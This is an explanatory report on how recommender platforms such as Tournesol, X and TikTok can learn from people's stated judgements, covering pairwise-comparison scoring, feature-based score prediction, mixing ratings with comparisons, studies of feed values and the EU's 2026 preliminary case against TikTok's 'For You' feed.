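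A third strategy causes trouble even for Tournesol, which doesn't use features. One participant looked first at the years of life each patient would gain, and turned to dependents only if those were close. Take three imaginary patients, and suppose that "close" means within five years:

| | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 20 | 0 |
| Patient B | 15 | 1 |
| Patient C | 10 | 2 |

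The participant considers dependents only when two people are close in age. She therefore chooses B over A and C over B because of their dependents, but A over C because those two are ten years apart. The Bradley-Terry model can only treat this cycle as noise, even though she applied a clear rule without making a mistake and would give the same answers next week. A Tournesol contributor could produce the same kind of cycle if she put accuracy first and considered clarity only when two videos were about equally accurate.

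Additive models can still be useful despite these findings. When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that weighing the features came closest to what they did, although they could not put numbers on the weights. Additive models also predicted most people's choices fairly well in the Pittsburgh food study. People's explanations can also be unreliable. Keswani and colleagues noticed that many participants confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. Even so, a model can be a good approximation for most pairs and still misrepresent people's reasoning on the pairs they care about most.

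Four of the 20 interviewees also changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while discussing it. One had dismissed patients' future working hours, then began to see them as a sign of the patients' quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence, and some thought more information about the patients might change their decision. The participant who reconsidered working hours had found a new reason, so it is hard to describe that change as a random error.

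### Looking for volitions

If people's first answers aren't always the ones they would stand by, a platform might try to learn their volitions instead, meaning the preferences they want to have. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt developed this idea with examples such as a drug addict who wants the drug (a first-order preference) but wishes he didn't (a second-order one). Similarly, a Tournesol contributor might favour a video because it mocks a politician she dislikes, yet wish she judged such videos more fairly.

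*Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that a recommender system can't infer people's second-order preferences from their behaviour and could hardly avoid asking about them. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) describe the same problem in medicine, where software may learn a radiologist's on-the-spot diagnoses even though its designers want her reflective judgement.

People can also answer without thinking, so Hoang and colleagues planned in 2021 to look for volitions in the response times and slider movements that Tournesol recorded. The kidney results suggest a simple rule, such as trusting slow answers more, would work badly. Slow answers were no more stable overall, because people took longer over the cases they found hard. *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for training AI models on human choices, even treats a faster answer as a sign of a stronger preference.

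A fast answer can mean that the question was easy or that the person didn't think. To tell which, Tournesol would need to compare a contributor's time on one pair with her time on equally difficult pairs. Slider movements are also ambiguous. Someone who drags the slider to 8 and then back to 3 may have reconsidered her opinion or may just be adjusting the slider's position.

Volition learning was still a research aim three years later. *Solidago* lists it as a possible improvement to the scoring software, whose current inputs don't include response times or slider movements. It refers to *Volition Learning* (2023) by Mohamed Lechiakh and Alexandre Maurer, one of the original Tournesol team, which is subtitled "What would you prefer to prefer?". To test a method for predicting the answer, researchers would need more than response times, such as the judgements that people still endorse after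 discussing them or returning to them a month later.

### Whether slower choices are fairer

Tournesol's developers also want slower judgements because, according to *Solidago*, the thoughtful judgements they hope to get from comparisons are less likely to exclude people from other groups. To support this, *Solidago* cites *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023), which starts from research showing that snap decisions are typically more prejudiced than deliberate ones. An algorithm that learns from snap decisions could pick up biases that its users don't want to act on.

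To look for this effect at scale, Agan and colleagues examined two Facebook algorithms. People scroll through News Feed and react to friends' posts fairly automatically, but think more carefully about whom to add as a friend from People You May Know. The researchers found significant bias against other groups in News Feed but no detectable bias in People You May Know. For example, White users were less likely to see posts by their Black friends, and Muslim users were less likely to see posts by Hindu friends.

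This fits the idea that algorithms learn more prejudice from automatic behaviour. However, the two algorithms also differ in other ways, since one ranks posts by existing friends and the other suggests new friends. Failing to detect a bias also doesn't prove there is none. According to a summary of the study by the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, the researchers use "preference" as shorthand for slower, more considered decisions, because nobody can know for certain what a person truly wants.

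The Facebook results don't support the claim that comparisons in particular lead to fairer judgements. People don't compare two items under either algorithm, and sending a friend request is closer to judging one item alone. Even when comparing videos, a contributor can drag the slider after a glance at the presenters. A better test would randomly assign people to compare videos or to rate them one at a time, with the same script read by presenters from different groups. Tournesol would have the evidence it needs if the comparisons showed less bias and people had also spent longer on them.

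### Noise or a preference still forming

The changed answers may mean that each person has a stable preference and that her answers vary around it. The kidney data fit this reading quite well. People hardly ever changed their answers on easy cases, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that they will waver on hard ones. Under that model, someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time scores the two options about 1.8 points apart. Instability at this level doesn't count against the model, which already assumes it.

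Some participants may also have been indifferent between the two patients and picked one because they had to. On Tournesol, an indifferent person can leave the slider at zero every time. If she moves it from 1 on one side to 1 on the other, the slider records a small change, whereas a forced choice would record a complete reversal. Tournesol's answers could therefore be more stable than the kidney choices. They could also be less stable, because people forget the details of videos they watched months ago.

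On this first reading, variation largely averages out when many people answer. Suppose 60 of 100 people usually prefer the lecture and 40 usually prefer the animation, and each person gives their usual answer 86% of the time. The lecture still wins, but with about 57% of the answers instead of 60%. Averaging helps little when a video has only a few judges, and it can't remove an influence that pushes everyone the same way, such as a misleading question or a scandal in that week's news.

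The other reading is that people often work out their preferences while answering. Keswani and colleagues cite psychological research in which people facing unfamiliar choices develop their preferences as they go, so their first few answers may not match their later ones. The interviews with people who found new reasons also support this reading, though they had only a few participants, and asking them to explain themselves may have prompted the changes. Both readings can be true of the same person, who may waver between two similar patients because she is indifferent, and change her mind about working hours because she has thought about them for the first time.

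*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) notes that a question's wording can influence the preferences people state. If people already have a preference, the best wording is the one that measures it most accurately. But if they form it while answering, the wording helps create it, and there may be no independent fact about which wording is right. "Should be largely recommended" may lead a contributor to think about a video's audience, while "good for the world" may lead her to think about its consequences. Tournesol could randomly assign contributors different wordings and publish how much the scores change.

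Repeating questions helps most when answers vary because of noise. If each answer independently matches a person's usual choice 86% of the time, the majority of three answers will match it about 95% of the time. Tournesol has too few comparisons to repeat every pair this way. But repeating a few pairs per contributor, some on the same day and some weeks apart, would show how much people waver and whether their views drift. If answers from the same day agreed much more often than answers from different weeks, noise alone would not explain the difference well. If a contributor has changed her mind for a reason, her latest answer should replace the old one, because an average of the two may represent a view she has never held.

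Asking people to deliberate first also has a different purpose under each reading. If the instability is noise, deliberation is a slow way to get a slightly more accurate answer. If people are still forming their views, it lets them hear the physics teacher's case for the lecture and the youth worker's case for the animation before committing themselves. Keswani and colleagues think such discussions could be desirable if they lead to a better picture of people's final preferences. But those preferences will then depend partly on who took part and which arguments they heard. A platform that arranges the discussion helps shape the opinions it collects, so it should at least publish the material it gives people and record their judgements before and after.

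## Scoring unrated videos and adding simple ratings, 2025 and 2026

Repeating questions or arranging discussions would take more of contributors' time, and they already leave nearly all of YouTube unjudged. To get more out of the judgements people do give, researchers at Tournesol and EPFL have proposed predicting scores for videos that a contributor hasn't compared, using facts such as which channel uploaded them. They have also proposed collecting quick ratings alongside the comparisons.

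### Predicting scores from features

In Tournesol's scoring model, a video that a contributor hasn't compared gets a score of zero, even if she has preferred twenty others from the same channel in every comparison. The driverless-car and food systems avoided this by learning a weight for each feature of an option.

A linear generalised Bradley-Terry model does the same with slider answers. The chance of each answer still depends on the difference between two scores, but the software searches for the best feature weights and computes the scores from them.

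Fageot and colleagues give a small example of how this can go wrong. Video A has the features (1, 0) and video B has (2, 0). Suppose, for illustration, that the first feature is the number of advertising breaks. If each break has the weight w, A scores w and B scores 2w, so A's lead over B is w − 2w = −w. When a contributor prefers A, the model can score A above B only by making w negative, which also lowers A's own score.

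With a uniform root law and a prior weight of 0.02 on each feature's weight, an answer of 6 out of 10 in favour of A gives w = −2.12. A's score falls from 0 to −2.12, and B's falls to −4.24. A third video with the features (0, 1) stays at 0, so A ranks below a video that nobody has judged, even though A won its only comparison.

This result is plausible if she cares only about advertising, since someone who prefers one break to two may like none best. But the model produces the same result when she preferred A for its clear explanations, because it can account for her answer only through advertising.

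### Features that keep the guarantee

The overlap between two videos, found by multiplying their matching features and adding the results, measures how far a push on one video's score moves the other's. A's overlap with itself is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and with B it is 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2. The comparison pushes A up and B down with equal force, so A rises by 1 from its own push and falls by 2 from the push on B, a net fall of 1.

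One repair is to give every video its own adjustment in addition to its features, which increases its overlap with itself. If that overlap goes from 1 to 2, the two effects on A cancel and its score does not change. With a larger adjustment, A's score rises. Fageot and colleagues show that a large enough adjustment restores monotonicity for any features and any given network of comparisons. However, the more a score depends on the video's own adjustment, the less the model can infer about other videos.

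They also identify features that are safe whatever comparisons people make. In the picture of pebbles and springs, these features may only add springs between similar videos and strengthen the pull towards zero. The test is to write the overlaps as a matrix, add any positive number to each diagonal entry, and invert the matrix. Every off-diagonal entry of the inverse must be zero or negative, and every row must have a positive sum. An off-diagonal entry of −k represents a spring of strength k between two videos, and a row's sum is the strength of that video's pull towards zero. The advertising example fails because B's row can have a negative sum, which represents a push away from zero.

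Grouping videos by channel passes the test. Each video's score is now

score = channel's score + s × video's own adjustment

where s controls how much videos on the same channel can differ. If s is 1, a video's overlap is 2 with itself, 1 with others on its channel and 0 with everything else. For a channel with two videos, the matrix and its inverse (leaving out the small addition to the diagonal) are

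| | Video 1 | Video 2 | Inverse: video 1 | Inverse: video 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video 1 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Video 2 | 1 | 2 | −1/3 | 2/3 |

The features act like a spring of strength 1/3 between the two videos and a pull of strength 1/3 on each. Larger channels follow the same pattern.

Suppose a contributor's only answer is a 6 in favour of the lecture on climate change over the animation, which comes from another channel. With s at 1, the lecture gets 1.16 and the animation −1.16. Every other video on the lecture's channel gets half the lecture's score, 0.58, and every other video on the animation's channel gets −0.58. With s at 2, the other videos get a fifth instead of half.

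The channel theorem requires groups that don't overlap. Adding topics as well as channels could break the guarantee, because two sets of features that are each safe can be unsafe together. Fageot and colleagues also found that random features were much less likely to be safe when there were many items and few features, as is usual on a large platform.

### What the simulations found

In one simulation, Fageot and colleagues generated 500 comparisons of 25 items whose true scores depended partly on features and partly on the item itself. A model with both parts estimated the scores more accurately than the ordinary model or a model with features alone. In another simulation, with 20 items and ten groups, giving the model the groups greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy.

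These gains arise partly because the researchers generated the scores with the same structure that the winning model assumed. The benefit on YouTube would depend on how much quality varies among a channel's videos. Tournesol could estimate this from its existing data by hiding some of a contributor's comparisons and testing whether knowing the channels helps predict them.

Channel scores would probably help most with new uploads, which could get a provisional score before anyone had compared them. But a channel could build a good reputation with careful science videos and then use it to promote a misleading one. Tournesol would also have to decide whether a predicted score counts as a vote. If it did, a contributor who had compared one video could influence the global scores of hundreds she had never seen.

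### Language models trained on comparisons

Developers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale. They often train a model on pairs of responses, one that a person chose and one they rejected. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) examines what such training guarantees when the score is a nonlinear function of the model's parameters. Its results cover direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that adjusts the language model directly to fit the choices.

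They prove a property called "local pairwise monotonicity". If training has settled where any small change to the parameters would worsen the fit, adding one more comparison with a tiny weight never shrinks the chosen response's lead over the rejected one. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the chosen response becomes more likely. Its probability could fall from 4% to 3% while the rejected response's falls from 2% to 1%. The ratio between them would rise from 2 to 3, but two percentage points would go to responses that nobody compared.

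Bareilles and colleagues found a condition that guarantees monotonicity for a response's own score. The condition is that no entry in a particular matrix, which has a row for every possible response, exceeds the diagonal entry of its row. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, so the researchers consider it highly unlikely that language models have this kind of monotonicity. This is a judgement rather than a proof, since a model could fail the condition and still be monotonic.

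Their experiments support the judgement. They trained six small Llama models on the UltraFeedback preference dataset and recorded the scores before and after each training step. The score of the chosen response sometimes fell, and that of the rejected response sometimes rose.

### The case for comparisons

Tournesol chose comparisons in 2021 partly because it feared that contributors would give every good video full marks. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, tested whether comparisons produce better data, using seven tasks on Mechanical Turk. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to compare items or to give each one a number. They turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher.

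| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, numbers | Median time, comparisons | Median time, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| People's ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
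| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparisons had the lower error in six of the seven tasks, and workers finished them faster in all seven. The last two tasks have no correct answers, so "error" there means how often workers disagreed with one another.

Shah and colleagues also proved that, in their models, the error in the estimated scores shrinks at the same rate under both methods as the number of answers grows. The method with sufficiently less noise per answer is therefore better, however many answers there are. When they estimated scores from five workers at a time, comparisons roughly halved the squared error for distances, from 0.330 to 0.168. For spelling mistakes, where the two kinds of answer were about equally noisy, the two methods had nearly identical errors.

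These results favour comparisons for quick tasks. However, results were split on the two tasks with no correct answer, which are the most like Tournesol's question. None of the tasks required participants to remember anything as long as a forty-minute lecture.

*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to prefer comparisons. In its model, everyone agrees on the order of the items, but each person has a hidden threshold and likes only the items above it. One person's likes can therefore only split the list in two. To separate two neighbouring items, the platform must find someone whose threshold lies between them, and it can't tell who that is without asking.

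They prove that a nearly perfect ranking of n items from likes needs a number of people proportional to n², while sorting by comparisons needs only about n log n answers. In the most favourable case, when thresholds are distributed like the items' scores, likes from a million people on 1,000 videos leave about one pair of neighbours undecided on average, while sorting the same videos by comparisons would take around 10,000 answers. If the best videos all lie above nearly everyone's threshold, likes won't reveal their order, which is the problem Tournesol feared.

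The model exaggerates the advantage of comparisons because it assumes that people can always order two items correctly, no matter how close they are. The kidney study found that people often contradict themselves when two options are close. Likes also carry less information than marks out of ten, although Villemaud and colleagues discuss extending their model to finer scales and noisy answers.

### What numbers add

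Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that scores contain some information even if every reviewer has a different scale. Suppose two reviewers each receive one of two videos at random. Each would give the better video a higher score, but nothing else is known about their scales. Since neither has seen both videos, they provide no rankings, and a platform that ignores their scores can only guess which video is better.

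Wang and Shah's method chooses the video with the higher mark with a probability that grows with the gap between the marks, for instance

probability = (1 + gap ÷ (1 + gap)) ÷ 2

Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the lecture 9 and the misleading clip 6, while a strict one would give them 4 and 3. If the lenient reviewer gets the lecture, the lecture receives 9 and the clip 3, and the method chooses the lecture 93% of the time. If the lenient reviewer gets the clip, the clip receives 6 and the lecture 4, and the method chooses the lecture only 17% of the time. Both assignments are equally likely, so the method is right 55% of the time. Always choosing the video with the higher mark would be right only half the time.

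The method works because when the better video leads, the gap is always larger than when it trails. It beats guessing whatever scales the reviewers use, which no rule can do without some randomness. But the advantage can be tiny, and the proof depends on assigning videos to reviewers at random, whereas Tournesol's contributors choose what they watch. Wang and Shah also limit their claim to careful work such as peer review, and accept that rankings are often easier and faster in quick online tasks.

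Fageot and colleagues say in *The Benefits of Diversity* that most published findings favour comparisons, and they cite Wang and Shah as the only exception they know of. The disagreement is narrower than that suggests, because Wang and Shah show that numbers contain more information than the rankings derived from them, but not that asking for numbers works better than asking for comparisons. Shah was an author of both papers.

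### Treating a rating as a comparison

SCoRa, short for "Scoring from Comparisons and Ratings", uses both. Fageot and colleagues introduced it in February 2026. It treats a rating as a comparison between the video and an imaginary one of neutral quality, whose score is called the threshold. If q is the rating, from −1 for the worst to 1 for the best, then

p(q) is proportional to g(q) × exp(q × (video's score − threshold))

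Here g is the root law for ratings, which describes how people rate a video exactly at the threshold. Comparisons follow the existing formula. The software learns the threshold and the scores together.

Suppose a contributor rates the lecture 6 out of 10 on a scale from −10 to 10, then gives the animation the same rating, and finally compares the two. With uniform root laws and a prior weight of 0.02 on every score and on the threshold, the results are:

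| Answers so far | Lecture | Animation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates the lecture 6 | 1.12 | 0 | −1.12 |
| Also rates the animation 6 | 0.76 | 0.76 | −1.53 |
| Also prefers the lecture by 2 | 1.01 | 0.53 | −1.54 |

After the second rating, the lecture's score falls, although the contributor has said nothing new about it. Her ratings now indicate that she gives high marks easily, so the software lowers the threshold. The lecture's lead over the threshold still grows slightly, from 2.25 to 2.29.

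Fageot and colleagues prove pairwise monotonicity for SCoRa. A more favourable comparison never shrinks a video's lead over the video it was compared with, and a higher rating never shrinks its lead over the threshold. If the model uses features, a video's own score can still fall, as in the advertising example. Without features, the original theorem should also rule out such a fall, since the threshold behaves like one more video.

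SCoRa also limits how far adding, removing or changing one judgement can move the scores. The limit is 4 points with the priors used in most of the first simulations, but 200 points with Tournesol's much weaker prior, where it would offer little protection.

A learned threshold could also be a better basis for the zero point of Tournesol's scores than the assumption that 15% of rated videos are worse than a random one. Ratings would provide evidence of each contributor's threshold.

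### When mixing helps

Fageot and colleagues first tested SCoRa on 100 simulated items, assuming that a rating and a comparison take the same effort. They kept the total effort fixed and used only ratings, only comparisons, or an equal number of each. All three worked about equally well, with comparisons alone slightly ahead, so mixing the two brought no gain.

They then changed four things. A comparison now took as much effort as three or eight ratings. The true scores followed a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few items are far better than the rest. The measure of accuracy gave much more weight to the best items. The software used the ratings to find promising items and then directed most comparisons at them.

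Under these conditions, a mix of comparisons and ratings consistently did best. The largest reported gain came when one comparison counted as eight ratings, all answers were yes or no, and the software was given which of five groups each item belonged to. With a budget equivalent to 100,000 ratings, the weighted correlation between estimated and true scores was about 0.6 for either kind of question alone and over 0.9 for a mix. Using anywhere from 10% to 90% of the budget on comparisons gave nearly the same result.

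A plausible explanation is that simple ratings quickly separate good items from bad ones but can't distinguish among the best, because raters judge them all against the same threshold. Comparisons among the best items can then show which are better. In a further test, starting with ratings also worked better than using comparisons for both stages.

The size of the gain is a poor guide to results on Tournesol, though. A budget of 100,000 allows 1,000 ratings of each item, while the average Tournesol video had about eleven comparisons from all contributors together in 2024. Gains were smaller at lower budgets, and Fageot and colleagues accept that one person can't realistically give many independent ratings of the same item. The accuracy measure also gives extreme weight to high-scoring items, because an item's weight grows exponentially with its score. If the best item scores 20 and the next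 15, the best one counts about 150 times as much.

The assumptions about effort are uncertain too. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, comparing took less time than giving numbers. Comparing two long videos may well be harder than clicking "like", but watching them takes most of the effort. Suppose a video lasts twenty minutes, rating it takes five seconds, and comparing it with one already watched takes twenty seconds. Comparing the video instead of rating it then adds only about 1% to the total time. In that case, the best argument for mixing ratings and comparisons is that a contributor who has just watched a video can provide both in almost no extra time.

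### What real contributors might do differently

The SCoRa experiments and the tests of channel-based scores all used simulated answers. The simulated people in the SCoRa experiments used the same scores for ratings and comparisons and never changed their threshold. Real people might become stricter after watching an excellent video. They might also apply different standards to ratings and comparisons, much as the employee in Pittsburgh favoured short drives in her comparisons but poorer recipients in her written rule. SCoRa would blend the two standards into one score.

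Tournesol could test this by asking a few hundred contributors to rate some videos and compare others, then checking how well each set of answers predicts judgements it has held back. Timing the answers would replace assumptions about the effort involved with measurements. Neither paper reports that Tournesol has put its method into use, though the platform may have adopted either one since.

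## Experiments, products and rules for feeds that follow stated judgements, 2023 to 2026

The SCoRa tests used simulated people. Other researchers have asked real users of X what they want in their own feeds or what they value in life, whereas Tournesol asks what the public at large should see. The experiments on X can still show how much a feed changes when it follows people's answers rather than their clicks.

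### Posts people say they want

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent posts from accounts that the person followed. Participants saw all the posts in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. For political posts, they also said whether the author was hostile to the opposing side.

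The table compares the algorithm's posts with the most recent ones in standard deviations, a measure of how much the recent posts differed from one another. If the answers followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the algorithm's average post angrier than about 68% of the recent ones.

| | Algorithm's posts compared with recent posts |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
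| Authors' hostility to the opposing side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' opinion of the side they oppose | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such posts, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such posts, politics only | −0.18 |

The algorithm's posts made readers feel both happier and angrier. Milli and colleagues had expected more happiness but less anger, on the theory that platforms keep whatever brings users back.

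Participants liked the algorithm's selection very slightly more overall, so engagement carries some information about what people want. For political posts, they preferred the recent ones. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithmic feed, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model of an impulsive self would predict.

The researchers then built the feed each participant would have seen if it had followed their answers. A post scored 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The ten posts with the highest scores made up the new feed, with ties broken at random. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

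Most of the drop in partisanship and hostility comes from users rejecting posts from the other political side. Suppose, as an invented example, that the algorithm shows a left-wing user four political posts from the left, two from the right and four about other subjects. Two of the left-wing posts insult the right, and both right-wing posts insult the left. If she rejects the two right-wing posts and posts about gardening replace them, the number of hostile posts falls from four to two, but all the political posts in her feed now come from the left, and all the remaining insults target the right. Milli and colleagues found roughly this pattern. The new feed contained fewer posts from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much hostility towards the other side as before. It made no significant difference to how people felt about either side.

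More thoughtful answers may not always be fairer to other groups. Agan and colleagues found no detectable bias by race or religion in the Facebook algorithm that learned from more deliberate choices, but Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism may be different, because people may still endorse it when they stop to think.

With only three possible answers, many posts tie. Someone who wants to see more posts like 14 of her 20, for example, gets ten of those 14 at random. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility to the opposing side, the feed contained much less hostility and no longer favoured the reader's own side more than the other feeds did. But the participants hadn't asked for this tie-break. The researchers added their own judgement of what a feed should contain, and someone would have to make that judgement on a real platform too.

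The simulation had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had picked around half of them for engagement. A larger pool might have included more civil posts from the other side. Nobody used the new feed, so the experiment can't show whether people would have stayed with it or how writers would have adapted. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall.

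### Values people hold and values a feed promotes

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares X's feed with people's broader values. In autumn 2024, the researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users and asked how much each person cared about 19 basic values from a theory by the psychologist S. H. Schwartz, such as tradition, caring and independence of thought. They used a language model trained on human ratings to identify the values expressed in each post. This let them estimate which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the "For You" feed.

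They compared each person's ranking of the values with the ranking implied by the feed, using a correlation that runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own values. It boosted posts about tradition, obeying rules and the security of society, and held back posts about caring, dependability and nature.

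The averages hide a difference between the parties:

| Correlation with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values promoted by the algorithm | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a replication, the correlation for promoted values was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The claim that X promotes posts at odds with its users' values therefore holds up well for Democrats but not for Republicans.

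Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People often reply to posts they object to, and under the weights that X published in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions in the study, but if all the rest had been likes, replies would have supplied about two thirds of the weighted total. Under the weights of August 2026, the share would be about 42%, assuming a like still counts 0.5.

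That explanation is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The researchers recorded 961 usable reactions from 149 people, which would include only about 65 replies. They also couldn't change X's weights to see whether the feed changed, and they say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

People may also want posts that clash with their values. A Democrat who cares little for tradition may follow a conservative columnist to understand the other side, and would not want X to hide his posts. The correlations measure how closely a feed matches its reader's values, which is only loosely related to whether the reader is glad to have it.

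A recommender can learn users' political positions from what they share. *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?* (Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti, 2026) describes a model trained on what nearly 40,000 X users had shared. The model's internal representation of these users reflected their positions from left to right, independently of age and gender. The researchers then altered this representation and measured the effects on the political leaning, variety and relevance of the recommendations. A designer could use the same technique to show people more or less content from their own side, but couldn't determine which is better from the sharing data.

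### Sliders for values

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) built a feed that people can adjust by value. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rates every post from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 values. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the software scores a post by multiplying each rating by its weight and adding the results. If a user sets caring to 1, wealth to −0.5 and the other values to 0, a post about neighbours repairing a flooded house, rated 5 for caring and 0 for wealth, scores 5. A post about a millionaire's charity gala, rated 4 on both, scores 2.

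In the first experiment, 141 people answered a questionnaire about their values. They then saw two unlabelled feeds side by side, made from posts in their own "For You" feed. One was in X's order, and the software had ranked the other by a value important to that person. Participants correctly identified the feed with more of that value 76% of the time. Over four rounds, 37% were right every time, compared with about 6% expected from guessing. They were right 90% of the time when the value was caring, but did no better than chance with the value of not upsetting others.

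In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider later recognised their feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who changed more than one. Some participants disliked having to choose which few sliders to move, while others found all 19 overwhelming.

These results show that the ranking noticeably does what people ask of it, but not that people are better off with it. Someone can tell which of two feeds has more posts about humility without wanting to read that feed for a week. The 47 participants who could move every slider produced feeds whose order barely correlated with X's (0.06), but their settings correlated only moderately with their questionnaire answers (0.39 on average). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues accept that people may not want their feeds to mirror their values. Someone who cares deeply about public safety, for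 example, may not want to see twenty posts about crime.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that pleasure and novelty were the strongest values in X's own feed, while Epstein and colleagues found that X boosts tradition and obedience to rules. Both findings can be true because the first team measured how strongly the feed expressed each value, and the second measured which posts the algorithm favoured among those from followed accounts. A feed can consist mostly of light entertainment and still favour posts about law and order over other posts from the same people.

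### Surveys and buttons

Platforms already collect some stated preferences. Milli and colleagues report that specialists at a workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues agreed that many platforms use predicted survey answers in their rankings, as YouTube does with its star ratings. The specialists also agreed that this can make people more likely to keep using a platform. Milli and colleagues also cite an experiment in which moving hostile political posts down people's Twitter feeds did not reduce how often they liked and shared posts. Following users' stated preferences may therefore reduce engagement less than companies fear.

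Feeds still rank content mostly by engagement, partly because behavioural data are much more plentiful than stated judgements. Companies that sell advertising also earn more when people stay longer, whether or not those people are glad they stayed.

Many platforms also offer a button such as "not interested" or "show less". Milli and colleagues cite research in which users often struggled to get the recommendations they wanted even with such controls. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues report from earlier studies that some people like other content in the hope of pushing unwanted posts out. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, goes further by letting users subscribe to feed algorithms that other people have built.

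A "not interested" button can work as designed and still change little if the ranking gives more weight to behaviour. For example, a platform might score each video by how many seconds it expects a user to watch, then subtract 10 if the user has marked the subject "not interested". It might expect a girl who finds it hard to look away from weight-loss videos to watch the next one for 45 seconds and a cookery video for 20. After she presses the button, the weight-loss video scores 35 and still ranks above the cookery video.

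### The European Commission and TikTok

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission made a similar accusation against TikTok, announcing its preliminary view that the "For You" feed breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU law that makes large platforms answerable for the harmful effects of their recommender systems. The Commission's press release, quoted in StartupCafe's *Fenomenul „rabbit hole” pe TikTok*, says the feed can lead people down "rabbit holes". When someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about losing weight, for instance, the algorithm treats this as a sign of interest and recommends more. The Commission says repeated exposure to them can increase sadness and anxiety, lower self-esteem and worsen eating disorders, and that vulnerable adults and minors are particularly at risk.

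The Commission argues that TikTok didn't properly assess this danger and that its safeguards are ineffective. Measures to vary the recommendations don't sufficiently reduce how often similar videos appear, and pressing "not interested" may not change the feed, because the algorithm gives watch time priority over a user's request to see less of something.

The Commission says TikTok should, for example, rely more on users' explicit preferences, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. It also suggests that TikTok stop using watch time as a signal for recommendations. That would be a drastic change for a service built on short videos that play one after another, where most viewers show their interest by not swiping away.

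In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes*, TikTok called the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. The Commission's public description doesn't give enough detail for an outsider to judge who is right. Researchers could test the "not interested" button by creating pairs of accounts with the same viewing history, pressing it for videos on one subject on only one account in each pair, and counting the videos on that subject that each account then receives.

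The findings come from an investigation that began in February 2024. The Commission had already objected to infinite scroll, autoplay and other features in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026), and to TikTok's protection of minors in July. ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK* sets out the remaining procedure. TikTok can inspect the case file and reply in writing, and the European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, gives its opinion. If the Commission then confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok can also offer binding changes, as it did in December 2025 to settle the part of the case about advertising.

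The Commission wants change because it thinks TikTok should respect what users say they want and should protect them from harm. Both aims favour removing the weight-loss videos for the girl who presses "not interested", but they can conflict when a teenager with an eating disorder asks for more dieting advice and means it. A feed that followed explicit preferences would give it to her. To justify refusing, someone has to judge that such videos shouldn't go to people like her, even when they ask for them.

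### Why personal settings don't add up to a public judgement

The viewer from the start of this account wanted the forty-minute climate lecture for herself but thought YouTube should recommend the animation to millions. If she asks for longer and more technical videos, her feed will show her the lecture. But she has no button for recording her opinion about what everyone else should be shown.

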